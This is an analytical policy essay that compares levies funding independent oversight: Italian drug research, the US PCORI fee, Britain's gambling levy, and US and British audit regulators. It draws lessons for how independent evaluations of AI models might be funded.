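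Half of the fund pays for the health service to use drugs for rare diseases, and drugs not yet on the market that offer hope to people with serious illnesses. The other half covers independent information about drugs, monitoring of side effects, research and staff training. The law calls in particular for trials that compare drugs with one another, but it does not set research's share. Companies pay the fund 5% of what they spend on promotion, excluding staff, so research gets some part of €2.50 for every €100 of that spending. The levy rate has since gone up by a further 2%, according to *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026).

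Article 48 gives no reason for basing the levy on promotional spending. A likely reason is that the companies that spend most on persuading doctors then contribute most to independent evidence. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* recommends the Italian model on roughly these grounds, as a counterweight to industry influence over how researchers select, design and publish studies. The levy also does not apply to companies' own research spending.

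Companies can shrink this base without promoting their drugs any less, because it excludes spending on sales staff. A company that spends €10 million on promotion, including €6 million on sales staff, owes 5% of the other €4 million, or €200,000. If it moves €1 million from advertising to hiring more sales staff, it owes €150,000. Companies also certify their own figures, so one could describe a promotional event as medical education and leave it out. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* discusses a similar weakness in Canada, where a review board is funded by fees for each piece of printed promotion, so its income depends on companies continuing to use print.

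A 5% charge is probably too small to change how companies market their drugs, because few would redirect €1 million to save €50,000. Relabelling marketing spending as something else costs almost nothing, so it is the greater danger to the fund.

### How AIFA chooses the studies

AIFA invites proposals on themes it selects. Its second call of 2025 offered €20 million for trials on antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine (treatment adapted to a patient's genes and circumstances). Each study could receive up to €1 million and last up to three years (AIFA, 2025).

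Only public and non-profit institutions could apply. Neither the applicant nor any other centre in the trial could hold the marketing licence for the drug under study or have a financial interest in common with the company that did. The lead investigator could not own the drug's patent. A committee of experts appointed by AIFA scores each proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria:

- novelty;
- scientific quality and method;
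- infrastructure and feasibility;
- value to the health service;
- the record of the investigator and the team.

A proposal needs at least 25 of the 45 points to qualify. The committee ranks the qualifying proposals, and AIFA's board approves the final list.

Drug companies pay for the research without choosing the questions or the researchers. They keep a little influence, because AIFA allows private money to cover the cost of the experimental drugs. A company could supply its product free only to the trials it liked. Researchers can usually buy a drug already on the market without the maker's consent, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased AI model.

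### Interrupted funding

The Italian programme began in 2005 and has stopped and restarted since. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) describes a separate stream for rare diseases that lasted only from 2005 to 2007. Further calls followed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but AIFA did not finalise the 2012 call until March 2016, and by then the programme was on hold. AIFA's list of more recent calls includes 2016, 2017 and 2018, then none until 2023. In September 2025 AIFA's president, Robert Nisticò, said he had kept a promise by restarting the calls (AIFA, 2025).

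| Calls | Money | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007, rare-disease stream | €13.7 million | 64 approved, of which 62 went ahead |
| 2005–2018, all nine calls | €43.5 million for rare diseases and rare cancers | 282, including 111 on rare diseases and rare cancers |
| 2025, rare diseases | €17.6 million awarded | 19 |
| 2025, antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine | €20 million available | 107 proposals received |

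AIFA announced the 19 rare-disease awards on 15 June 2026. *AIFA finanzia 19 progetti sulla ricerca per le malattie rare* (insalutenews.it, 2026) reports that this money came under a 2021 law on rare diseases. The average award was about €924,000, up from about €214,000 in the first three years, so AIFA now supports fewer, larger studies on rare diseases. AIFA (2025) announced in November 2025 that the other 2025 call had drawn 32 proposals on antimicrobial resistance and 75 on precision medicine. AIFA was still validating these proposals seven months after the deadline.

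Italian law makes drug companies pay the levy every year, even if AIFA, the country's medicines agency, doesn't issue a call for research proposals. A compulsory levy can therefore bring in money every year without giving researchers steady work. That would be a serious problem for AI evaluators, who could lose scarce specialists to AI developers during even a one-year gap in work.

### What the Italian studies produced

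Traversa and colleagues found that 39 of the 62 rare-disease projects (63%) had led to a publication in a scientific journal by November 2015. After allowing for the shorter time later projects had had to finish, the researchers estimated a 77% chance of publication within about nine years. The median time from contract to publication was 74 months.

This is a good record by the standards of medical research. Of 894 trials with patients that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003, only 59% had been published in full after a median of 11.6 years. AIFA's contracts may have helped, because they obliged researchers to publish. AIFA also released money only as projects reached agreed milestones, and could reclaim unspent funds from any that stopped early.

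But six years is a long time for a government to wait for results. Traversa and colleagues suggest that the lack of quick results may have led to a "shortsighted decision" to end the rare-disease stream. They also mention scepticism about the quality of independent research. The programme could have done little to dispel it by 2008, because most of its trials were still running. Evaluations of AI models take days or months, so an AI fund could show results sooner.

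Traversa and colleagues sorted the 39 publications by their stated conclusions. Four reported potential breakthroughs, six confirmed a treatment already in use, six reported evidence against such a treatment, and 23 gave encouraging early evidence that needed further trials. Relying on researchers' own conclusions probably makes the programme look somewhat more successful than it was.

One of the four potential breakthroughs compared two versions of a clotting protein for haemophilia, a disease in which blood fails to clot. The 251 patients received either a version taken from donated plasma or a genetically engineered one. Patients on the engineered version developed treatment-blocking antibodies at nearly twice the rate of those on the plasma version. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on this protein, mostly on the engineered version, and the plasma version cost at least 30%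 less. On those figures, switching completely to the plasma version would save roughly €50 million a year, more than three times the cost of the whole rare-disease stream. Traversa and colleagues do not report that the health service achieved this saving.

One trial funded by the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) led explicitly to a regulatory decision. The trial tested low-dose rituximab for a blood-vessel disease linked to hepatitis C, and AIFA then allowed the health service to provide that dose to all patients with the condition. AIFA had the power to act on the results itself, whereas a body that commissions AI evaluations might only be able to pay for them.

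### America's fee on health insurance

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, funds research that compares treatments. *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* explains that PCORI requires researchers to address questions that matter to patients and to involve patients in the work. Much of PCORI's money comes from a dedicated trust fund that receives an annual fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own staff.

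Insurers pay the fee as a fixed sum for each person they cover. It began at $1 and is $3.84 for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, according to *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)*, a guide from the IRS, the federal tax agency. The government raises the rate each year in line with national health spending. Public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid are exempt.

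This base is much harder to shrink than Italy's. Insurers cannot easily hide customers and must count them by set rules, under which an employee and a dependent child usually count as two people. The fee is also too small to make anyone drop their insurance.

PCORI's payers do not make the products it studies, whereas drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their own applications. Insurers still have an interest in PCORI's findings, but it is often the opposite of the drug companies' interest, because insurers gain when a cheap treatment proves as good as an expensive one. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a charge on the businesses that buy AI services.

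Drug and device makers still have seats on PCORI's board, alongside patients, clinicians, insurers and government officials. Congress also barred PCORI from using the cost of each additional year of healthy life as a threshold for deciding which treatments are worth buying. PCORI can establish that one drug works better than another, but it cannot recommend the kind of price cut-off that insurers might find most useful. Legislators who set up an AI evaluation fund could narrow its remit in the same way, and choosing evaluators independently would not make up for that.

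Congress also gave the fee an end date. It was due to expire on 30 September 2019, according to EY's *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025), but Congress didn't extend it until 20 December, almost three months late. That extension was for ten years, so PCORI will need another by the autumn of 2029. An end date forces legislators to review a levy, but it also gives opponents of the research a regular opportunity to stop it.

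### Would companies have paid for the same research?

Traversa and colleagues argue persuasively that companies would probably not have paid for many of the Italian studies. About two-thirds of the projects concerned diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000, so the potential market was small. Others tested off-patent drugs or unlicensed uses. If doctors already prescribe a drug for an unlicensed use, a good result adds few sales, while a bad one reduces them. An AI developer has much the same incentive when deciding whether to pay for a deeper search for dangers in a model that is already selling well.

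The design of the studies supports this view. In 22 of the 62 projects, researchers compared the treatment with another active treatment, which companies tend to see as risky because their product may do worse. The Italian projects were also larger and more rigorous than most research on rare diseases. They had a median of 60 patients and 63% were randomised, compared with a median of 29 patients and 36% randomised in an international register.

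Some of the studies might have gone ahead without the levy. The Telethon charity was already supporting one of the four potential breakthroughs, a gene therapy for a severe immune disorder, and AIFA's money extended it to more patients. Makers of plasma products had a commercial interest in the haemophilia result. The levy also hasn't reversed the wider decline, as De Paola and colleagues found that non-commercial trials on rare diseases in Italy shrank between 2022 and May 2026.

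Researchers could use AIFA's scoring system to measure the levy's effect more directly. They could compare proposals that just missed funding with those that just received it, and count how many of the unsuccessful ones found money elsewhere. The two groups should be of similar quality, but a single call would have too few such proposals for a firm answer.

It is still unclear whether levy-funded trials reach different findings from industry-sponsored ones. Traversa and colleagues did not make that comparison, and Cochrane's review groups all non-industry sponsors together. The Italian results are not obviously less favourable to treatments. Only six of the 39 publications reported results against a treatment, so about 85% were encouraging in some way, which falls between the two figures for the most-cited trials. These percentages measure different things, because AIFA had no product of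 its own for a result to favour. A fair test would compare levy-funded and industry-sponsored trials of the same drug, for the same disease and against the same alternative.

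## Britain's change from voluntary gambling contributions to a statutory levy

Until 2025, gambling companies in Great Britain decided how much to give towards researching, preventing and treating gambling-related harm, and which charities to give it to. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy, and public bodies decide how to spend it. The same industry has funded the same kind of work both voluntarily and under a legal requirement, which helps to show whether contributions to a pooled fund need to be compulsory.

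### A duty to give any amount

Even under the old system, the Gambling Commission required the gambling companies it licensed to contribute each year to one or more organisations working on research, education or treatment, as the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* explains. The Commission approved the list of organisations but set no minimum payment.

Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and services. It asked each company for 0.1% of its gross gambling yield, the amount customers stake minus their winnings. It asked companies with a yield below £250,000 to give at least £250, according to GambleAware's *2022/23 Supporters*.

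Some companies gave far less. The Herald reported an accusation that one company had donated 1p, and Kate Lampard, then GambleAware's new chairwoman, called some companies "fare dodgers". SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024) reports that GameBeat Studio gave £7 and a bookmaker trading as Gus Bookmakers gave £10 between April and June 2024. A £7 gift would match the 0.1% request only if the company's yield were £7,000.

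GambleAware's target was £10 million a year. The industry missed it in 2018/19, donating £9.6 million (GambleAware, *2018/19 supporters*), and first reached it the following year (SBC News, *GambleAware donations top £10m for 2019/20*, 2020). Donations then rose almost fivefold in four years. The table excludes regulatory settlements, which companies pay after breaking the Commission's rules.

| Year, April to March | Voluntary donations to GambleAware |
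|---|---|
| 2018/19 | £9.6 million |
| 2019/20 | £10.05 million |
| 2020/21 | About £20 million |
| 2021/22 | £34.7 million |
| 2022/23 | At least £43.5 million |
| 2023/24 | £49.5 million |

The increase came from a few companies. In 2019 the owners of William Hill, Ladbrokes Coral, Paddy Power Betfair, Sky Bet and Bet365 promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1%, as Big Issue's *Gambling firms to pay £60m to help addicts after missing target* reported. The four largest operators supplied 89% of GambleAware's donations in 2021/22, according to GambleAware (2022), and 94% in 2023/24.

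These companies appear to have met their pledge. Their trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, said on PoliticsHome that the four gave £122.5 million between 2020 and March 2024, more than the £100 million they had pledged for that period. That is the industry's own count, but GambleAware's figures show a similar rise. Large companies can evidently sustain a voluntary fund for several years if they have publicly promised to.

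The promise expired in March 2024, before the levy existed. GambleAware received only £294,723 in donations over the next three months and £4.6 million in the three months after that. Its total income, including settlements, fell from £86.5 million in 2023/24 to £29.7 million in 2024/25, according to SBC News' *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (2026). Even if all £29.7 million had been donations, donations would have fallen by 40%. Companies knew a levy was coming, so they may have cut their donations more than they otherwise would have. The AI Safety Fund is also a voluntary pool, so it faces the same risk whenever its contributors' commitments end.

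### Did donors influence the research?

Operators could also choose another charity. In the year to March 2024, they gave £50 million to GambleAware and £2.9 million to GamCare, which runs the national gambling helpline, according to the Gambling Commission. In June 2020, the Betting and Gaming Council announced that five of its members would send their promised increase to GambleAware instead of a different charity, Action Against Gambling Harms. GambleAware therefore had reason to avoid offending its largest donors, much as an AI evaluator has reason to avoid offending a developer that might hire it again.

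The main evidence that this affected research comes from *Fair Game*, a 2013 study by anthropologists at Goldsmiths, University of London. They interviewed 109 people who produced or used gambling research, 67 of them in the UK. According to GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research* (2020), they concluded that the industry kept some influence over voluntary contributions even when an intermediary administered them. Researchers preferred not to take industry money, but felt pressure to accept it when they had no alternative. Other funding was rare because the general research councils expected specialist gambling charities to pay.

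The Goldsmiths team also argued that dependence on the industry made studies less critical, according to The Independent's *Is gambling research biased?* One British researcher who spoke to the team could not name a leading colleague who had never taken the industry's money. Much of the funding then came through the Responsible Gambling Trust, later renamed GambleAware.

Interviews are good evidence of how researchers felt about their funding, but weaker evidence that the funding changed their results. People with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed, and a researcher may sincerely misjudge why a colleague avoided a subject. The study also predates the large increase in donations.

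GambleAware described its governance as "extremely robust" and wrote that the industry had "absolutely no input, influence or authority over any of its activity". Disclosures by researchers it funded give this some support. Forward, Bramley and colleagues declared in *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts* that the Gambling Commission, not GambleAware or its donors, decided which research to fund and which questions to ask.

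If so, operators could not suppress an awkward study by rewriting its question. They could still give less the following year, or give to somebody else, and both the charity and its researchers knew this. But GambleAware repeatedly asked the government to make contributions compulsory, which suggests that it did not simply do what its donors wanted.

The voluntary system probably affected who carried out the research. In 2020 a group of British clinicians and scientists founded a research network on behavioural addictions that refuses all gambling-industry money. The network has complained of "a marked lack of dedicated explicit independent funding" for research into gambling disorder (Medical Xpress, 2022). Scientists who refuse industry money and cannot find other funding must leave the subject, so those who remain will tend to be those most comfortable with industry funding. This could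 narrow the range of research even if nobody alters a result.

*Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* recommended a compulsory levy of 1%, with an independent body such as the Medical Research Council distributing the research money through national calls. The government later chose a system close to this one. In AI, a similar levy could fund evaluators such as METR, which refuses payment from developers but might accept the same companies' money if a public body collected and awarded it.

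### How the levy works

The government announced its decision in November 2024, calling the voluntary system "no longer fit for purpose" in UK Parliament's *Statutory gambling levy and stake limit for online slots* (2024). It welcomed the recent growth in donations but said more money alone would not make the system effective and fair.

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025), which took effect on 6 April 2025, rely on section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005, so ministers did not need a new Act of Parliament. They had the power to impose a levy throughout the years when some companies were giving a few pounds. The power to impose a levy evidently does little to discourage free-riding if nobody expects the government to use it soon.

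Gambling businesses pay the levy on their previous year's gross gambling yield, at a rate that depends on the type of business. The Gambling Commission's *Statutory gambling levy* (2025) says the rates differ to keep the levy's impact proportionate.

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software suppliers | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% |
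| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% |
| Society lotteries and the firms that manage them | 0.1% of a narrower measure of income |

An online operator with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million, compared with the £100,000 that GambleAware would have requested. Businesses that would owe less than £10 pay nothing. The National Lottery is exempt because it has its own legal framework and already contributes to similar work.

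The Gambling Commission sends invoices each September and companies must pay by 1 October. Most companies' first bills were based on only nine months of figures, which the Commission scaled up to a full year. A company that fails to pay can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*. Frontier developers generally have no comparable licence to lose, although New York's ban on operating a frontier model without paying the state's charge would work similarly.

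Ministers fixed the division of the money in advance:

- 50% pays for treatment, which NHS England commissions in England.
- 30% pays for prevention, under the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department.
- 20% pays for research. Most of this goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, and a small part to the Gambling Commission for research that informs its regulation.

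The Scottish and Welsh governments receive part of the treatment and prevention money. Operators do not choose the recipients or the research questions. A board chaired by a civil servant from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport oversees the system, and its ten members are appointed because of their official roles, according to SBC News' *DCMS updates governance remit of new UK gambling levy* (2025).

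### Who had been underpaying

The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in December 2025 that the levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year. The government had expected £90 million to £100 million, according to the Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*, so receipts were nearly 20% above the top of that range. Companies with remote licences, which cover online gambling, paid about 83% of the total, according to Murray's *Gambling* (2025).

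The levy's £120 million is about 45% more than the £83 million GambleAware received in 2023/24, which included £33.5 million from regulatory settlements. Comparing the levy with only the other £49.5 million would overstate the increase. Settlements no longer support this work automatically, because the Gambling Commission's *Consolidated Fund to receive regulatory settlement money* (2026) announced in July that they would go to the government's general account.

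More strikingly, the levy appears to shift much of the funding to companies outside the four largest operators. Those four gave GambleAware £46.6 million in 2023/24, when their contributions were due to reach 1% of gross gambling yield. If they did give 1%, their combined yield was about £4.7 billion. Even at the top levy rate, they would owe about £51 million on that, leaving almost £70 million for other companies to pay. These other companies gave GambleAware only £2.9 million in 2023/24, and the Betting and Gaming Council puts their yearly donations to all causes at around £10 million.

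This estimate is rough because the four companies may have grown since then, or given somewhat less than 1%. But even if their yield were a third higher, they would owe no more than £68 million, and everyone else would pay over £50 million.

Most of these other companies may have given what GambleAware requested. To owe £70 million at a rate of 1.1%, they would need a combined yield of at least £6.3 billion, and the requested 0.1% of that is £6.3 million. They donated around £10 million, so they could have met the request on average, even though some gave almost nothing. The request was low, probably because a charity that depends on donations has to ask for an amount that donors will accept. The levy stopped some companies from paying almost nothing, but it probably raised more money by increasing what companies owed than by ending these tiny payments.

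There are few frontier AI developers and most are large, so their contributions to a voluntary fund might resemble those of the four biggest gambling companies more than those of the hundreds of smaller ones. The fund could raise substantial sums while its members were under public pressure. The larger danger is that several members would stop paying at the same time, as happened to GambleAware after March 2024.

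Smaller gambling companies objected to the new charge. The government first proposed rates of 1% for online operators and 0.4% for betting shops, payable only by businesses with a yield above £500,000. It then raised both rates, and the final rules exempt only levy bills below £10. A betting business with a yield of £400,000 would have owed nothing under the original proposal and now owes £2,000. Independent bookmakers argued for a lower rate and pointed out that arcades would pay only 0.1% under the proposal. The final rate for adult gaming centres is 0.2%.

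### The handover to public commissioners

GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory levy but expected to remain in charge of spending the money, according to SBC News. Ministers gave that job to public bodies instead, and the charity closed on 31 March 2026.

The change left a gap between voluntary and levy funding. Companies' duty to contribute ended in March 2025, their first levy payments were due that October, and charities in England could not draw on prevention grants until April 2026. The Gambling Commission had prepared by letting GambleAware use the £33.5 million in settlements to stabilise services during the transition. SBC News reported in *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) that GamCare also had to protect itself and built up a £16 million reserve.

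Applicants for prevention grants had just over three weeks to bid, from 14 January to 6 February 2026. OHID published its decisions on 7 April, a week after GambleAware closed. OHID provisionally awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations, according to its *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026). A separate £12 million went to local councils.

Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* reports that charities that missed out could apply for a temporary fund covering up to three months of their former income. The fund was open only to charities that had used money from the voluntary system, which excluded those that had refused industry money on principle. According to Public Health Wales, applications for charity grants in Wales did not open until 31 August, five months after GambleAware closed.

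Organisations on both sides of the old argument about industry money were unhappy. EPIC Restart Foundation, which supports people recovering from gambling addiction, had received £454,000 from GambleAware in a year and got nothing in OHID's first round. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that OHID had shut out some independent charities with a public health approach, and that the established system might continue under another name.

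The first awards make that complaint somewhat plausible. The largest were £4 million to GamCare and £3 million to the education charity YGAM, and GambleAware had funded both organisations heavily. But experienced organisations may have written the best applications. OHID also made all applicants promise that they would take no direct industry money after 1 April 2026, apart from lottery money, and that they would review any materials they had used while receiving funds from the industry or GambleAware.

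On 6 November, OHID added seven organisations to the programme, including Gambling with Lives (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026). Total funding rose to £39.7 million for 40 organisations (Evans, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*, 2026).

An AI levy could avoid much of this disruption if the government collected the first year's money before ending older arrangements and paid existing evaluators until it had signed new contracts.

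### Has the research changed?

Research should receive about £24 million a year if the levy continues to raise £120 million. UKRI began by inviting bids for a centre to coordinate the work, for partnerships between researchers and other organisations, and for rapid reviews of existing evidence. These reviews may show little of the levy's effect because they have to rely largely on studies done under the voluntary system.

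UKRI's programme is still very new, so nobody can yet tell whether researchers reach different conclusions when UKRI, rather than GambleAware, pays them. Italy's levy-funded drug studies typically took about six years to reach publication, though gambling surveys may be faster. The annual levy report that Murray promised in *Gambling* (2026) covers how the commissioners spent the money, not what researchers found.

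The best comparison would match studies from the two systems that asked the same question, such as whether limits on online deposits reduce losses, and used equally good data. Even then, different findings would not necessarily mean that industry money had biased the older work. UKRI may attract scientists who previously refused to study gambling, and their methods may differ as well as their views of the industry. If companies still decide which researchers can see customers' betting records, the new studies could also miss the same things as the old ones.

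## Levies for audit oversight in the United States and Britain

Companies listed on American stock markets pay a yearly levy to have their auditors inspected, but they still hire and pay those auditors. The levy, called the accounting support fee, funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits and disciplines firms that break the rules. Britain has a similar overseer, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which has relied heavily on voluntary payments from companies.

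### How the accounting support fee works

Section 109 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, reproduced in the US Code's *§7219. Funding* (2021), requires the PCAOB to draw up an annual budget and recover it through the fee, which cannot exceed the budgeted expenses. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students instead of the PCAOB's budget, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to punish audit firms or to spare them.

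According to the PCAOB's *2025 Budget*, audit firms' registration and annual fees covered only $1.3 million of the $399.7 million budget, or about 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from the companies and brokers whose accounts the firms audit, so an audit firm unhappy with an inspection had almost no money to withhold.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB budget | 384.7 | 399.7 | 362.1 |
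| Total fee | 358.8 | 374.9 | 306.0 |
| Paid by listed companies | 331.0 | 346.1 | 280.3 |
| Paid by brokers and dealers | 27.8 | 28.8 | 25.7 |

The fee is smaller than the budget partly because the PCAOB keeps a reserve to cover the first five months of the following year and charges less when that reserve is larger than needed.

Listed companies divide their part of the fee in proportion to their average stock-market value over the previous calendar year. Brokers and dealers divide theirs by net capital, which is roughly their liquid assets minus their debts. The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* exempts companies worth $75 million or less, investment companies (such as mutual funds) worth $500 million or less, and brokers with net capital of $5 million or less. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding*, the original reason for charging by size was that larger companies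 tend to need more complex audits.

Suppose the paying companies had a combined market value of $60 trillion, a figure invented for illustration. A company worth $60 billion would owe 0.1% of the $280.3 million for 2026, or $280,300. Investment companies count at a tenth of their value, so one worth $60 billion would owe about $28,000. A company worth $80 million would owe $400 after rounding, and one worth $70 million would owe nothing. If every company's value doubled, most bills would stay the same, because each company's share of the total would not change.

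This formula puts most of the cost on the largest companies. According to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*, the PCAOB sent its first bills to more than 8,500 companies. The 1,000 largest owed 87% of the total, and just under two-thirds of all the companies billed owed $1,000 or less.

The PCAOB relies on auditors to help collect the fee. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice, and late payers owe interest at 6% a year. An auditor generally cannot give a company a clean opinion on its accounts while any of the fee is overdue. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an auditor may accept the company's word that it has paid. A company that needs its audit for a regulatory filing can get one exception per bill, of up to 15 business days. A company that thinks its bill is wrong can ask for a correction. An AI levy could similarly bar evaluators from issuing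 a favourable report on a developer with an unpaid bill.

None of this money pays for audits. Enron's audit in 2000 cost roughly 90 times the $280,300 in the example. A company in Enron's position today would still negotiate that price directly with its auditor.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table gives this rate for all inspected firms and for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which together audit about 80% of the market by value. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025), the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

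| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | — | 8% |

These rates do not show a steady benefit from inspection. *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, a post on the accounting blog Going Concern, describes a slow fall in Big Four deficiencies through the 2010s, before the sharp rise in the table. The PCAOB inspected these firms throughout.

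PCAOB staff suggested several reasons for the improvement in 2024, including more face-to-face work, better training and closer supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that quality improved again across a broad range of firms in 2025.

The Big Four's latest improvement was large enough to make some observers suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that progress sped up as the deficiency rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. KPMG had the worst Big Four rate in 2025, at 13%, but this was better than any of the four had achieved a year earlier. Either better audits or more lenient inspectors could explain this pattern. Inspectors still reported deficiencies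 in 34% of the BDO audits they examined and 33% of Grant Thornton's.

The rates would be hard to interpret even if the inspectors were equally strict every year. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or allow comparisons between years. It adds that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center speaks for the audit industry and has an interest in making deficiencies look minor, but it is right that an auditor can gather too little evidence and still approve accurate accounts.

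Academic studies provide better evidence because they compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. For years, several countries, including China, kept PCAOB inspectors out even though some of their companies sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) and found that auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The main limitation is that countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits.

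Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett avoided some of this problem in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) by comparing companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times. They measured how strongly share prices moved when a company announced unexpected profits or losses, because investors should react more to figures they trust. Reactions grew stronger once the inspection regime covered a company's auditor, compared with companies whose auditors it did not yet cover. This is good evidence that oversight made accounts more credible to investors, but investors' trust is only an indirect measure of accuracy.

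These findings are stronger evidence for licensing than for a levy that pays for evaluations. Companies chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so any improvement came from oversight alone. The studies cannot show how much more the audits would have improved if companies had also been unable to choose and pay their auditors.

### Britain's voluntary levy

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards and inspects audits, while companies choose and pay their auditors. The FRC has asked listed and large private companies to contribute to its costs, though the law did not require them to pay. Professional bodies for accountants have paid another part.

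Section 17 of the Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004 allows ministers to impose a levy by regulation, but they left the power unused and let the voluntary system continue. They did the same for years with their power to impose a gambling levy.

After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the government asked Sir John Kingman, the chairman of the insurer Legal & General, to review the FRC. His *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council*, published that December, criticised the FRC's dependence on voluntary money and recommended a new regulator with a statutory levy. As in gambling, a regulator funded by a voluntary levy may hesitate to offend its donors, and companies that refuse to pay leave the cost to others.

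The government accepted the plan for a new regulator, to be called the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Ministers promised a draft bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, but by the end of 2025, seven years after Kingman reported, Parliament had not passed the legislation.

The FRC's survival suggests that many companies will pay a modest, predictable charge without a legal duty. A voluntary fund for AI oversight might therefore last longer than GambleAware's experience implies, if the sums stayed small. But the FRC could spread its costs over many companies, so losing any one would hardly have mattered, whereas an AI fund would depend on a handful. The British delay also shows the danger of treating a voluntary levy as temporary, since ministers have little reason to spend time replacing a system that works tolerably well.

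### Political control of the PCAOB

American companies are legally required to pay the PCAOB, but that has not protected it from politicians. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, which oversees it. The House passed the transfer in May as part of a budget bill. In June the parliamentarian, who advises on Senate procedure, ruled that the provision did not qualify for the rules that let a budget bill pass by simple majority, and senators dropped it.

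The SEC could also change the PCAOB because it appoints the board and approves the budget, fee and auditing standards. Erica Williams, the chair, was forced out in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three new members, leaving George Botic as the only remaining member of the previous board. The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects.

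The SEC also influences the budget well before voting on it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process for that year. The PCAOB sent the SEC an outline in March 2025, and the SEC responded with guidance. The PCAOB then submitted a preliminary budget, and the SEC responded formally in November. The PCAOB's board adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January.

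The 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, and the fee fell by 18.4%. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" (SEC (2026)). Some of the largest cuts were to board members' pay. Thomson Reuters expected the chair's pay to fall from $672,676 to about $323,000, and that of other members from $546,891 to about $317,000 (*PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The budget also removed much of the money for recruitment and relocation, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

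Supporters of the cuts can argue that the salaries were excessive and that a leaner body can still do the work. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* says the budget will keep inspections in China and Hong Kong at current levels, and that standard-setting and enforcement will continue. It is too early to tell whether audits have suffered.

Enforcement fell before the budget did. The PCAOB completed 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. It had finished most of those 37 cases before Williams left in July. Its 2025 budget was $15 million larger than its 2024 budget, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the decline. A change of leadership seems a more likely cause, though case numbers vary from year to year for other reasons.

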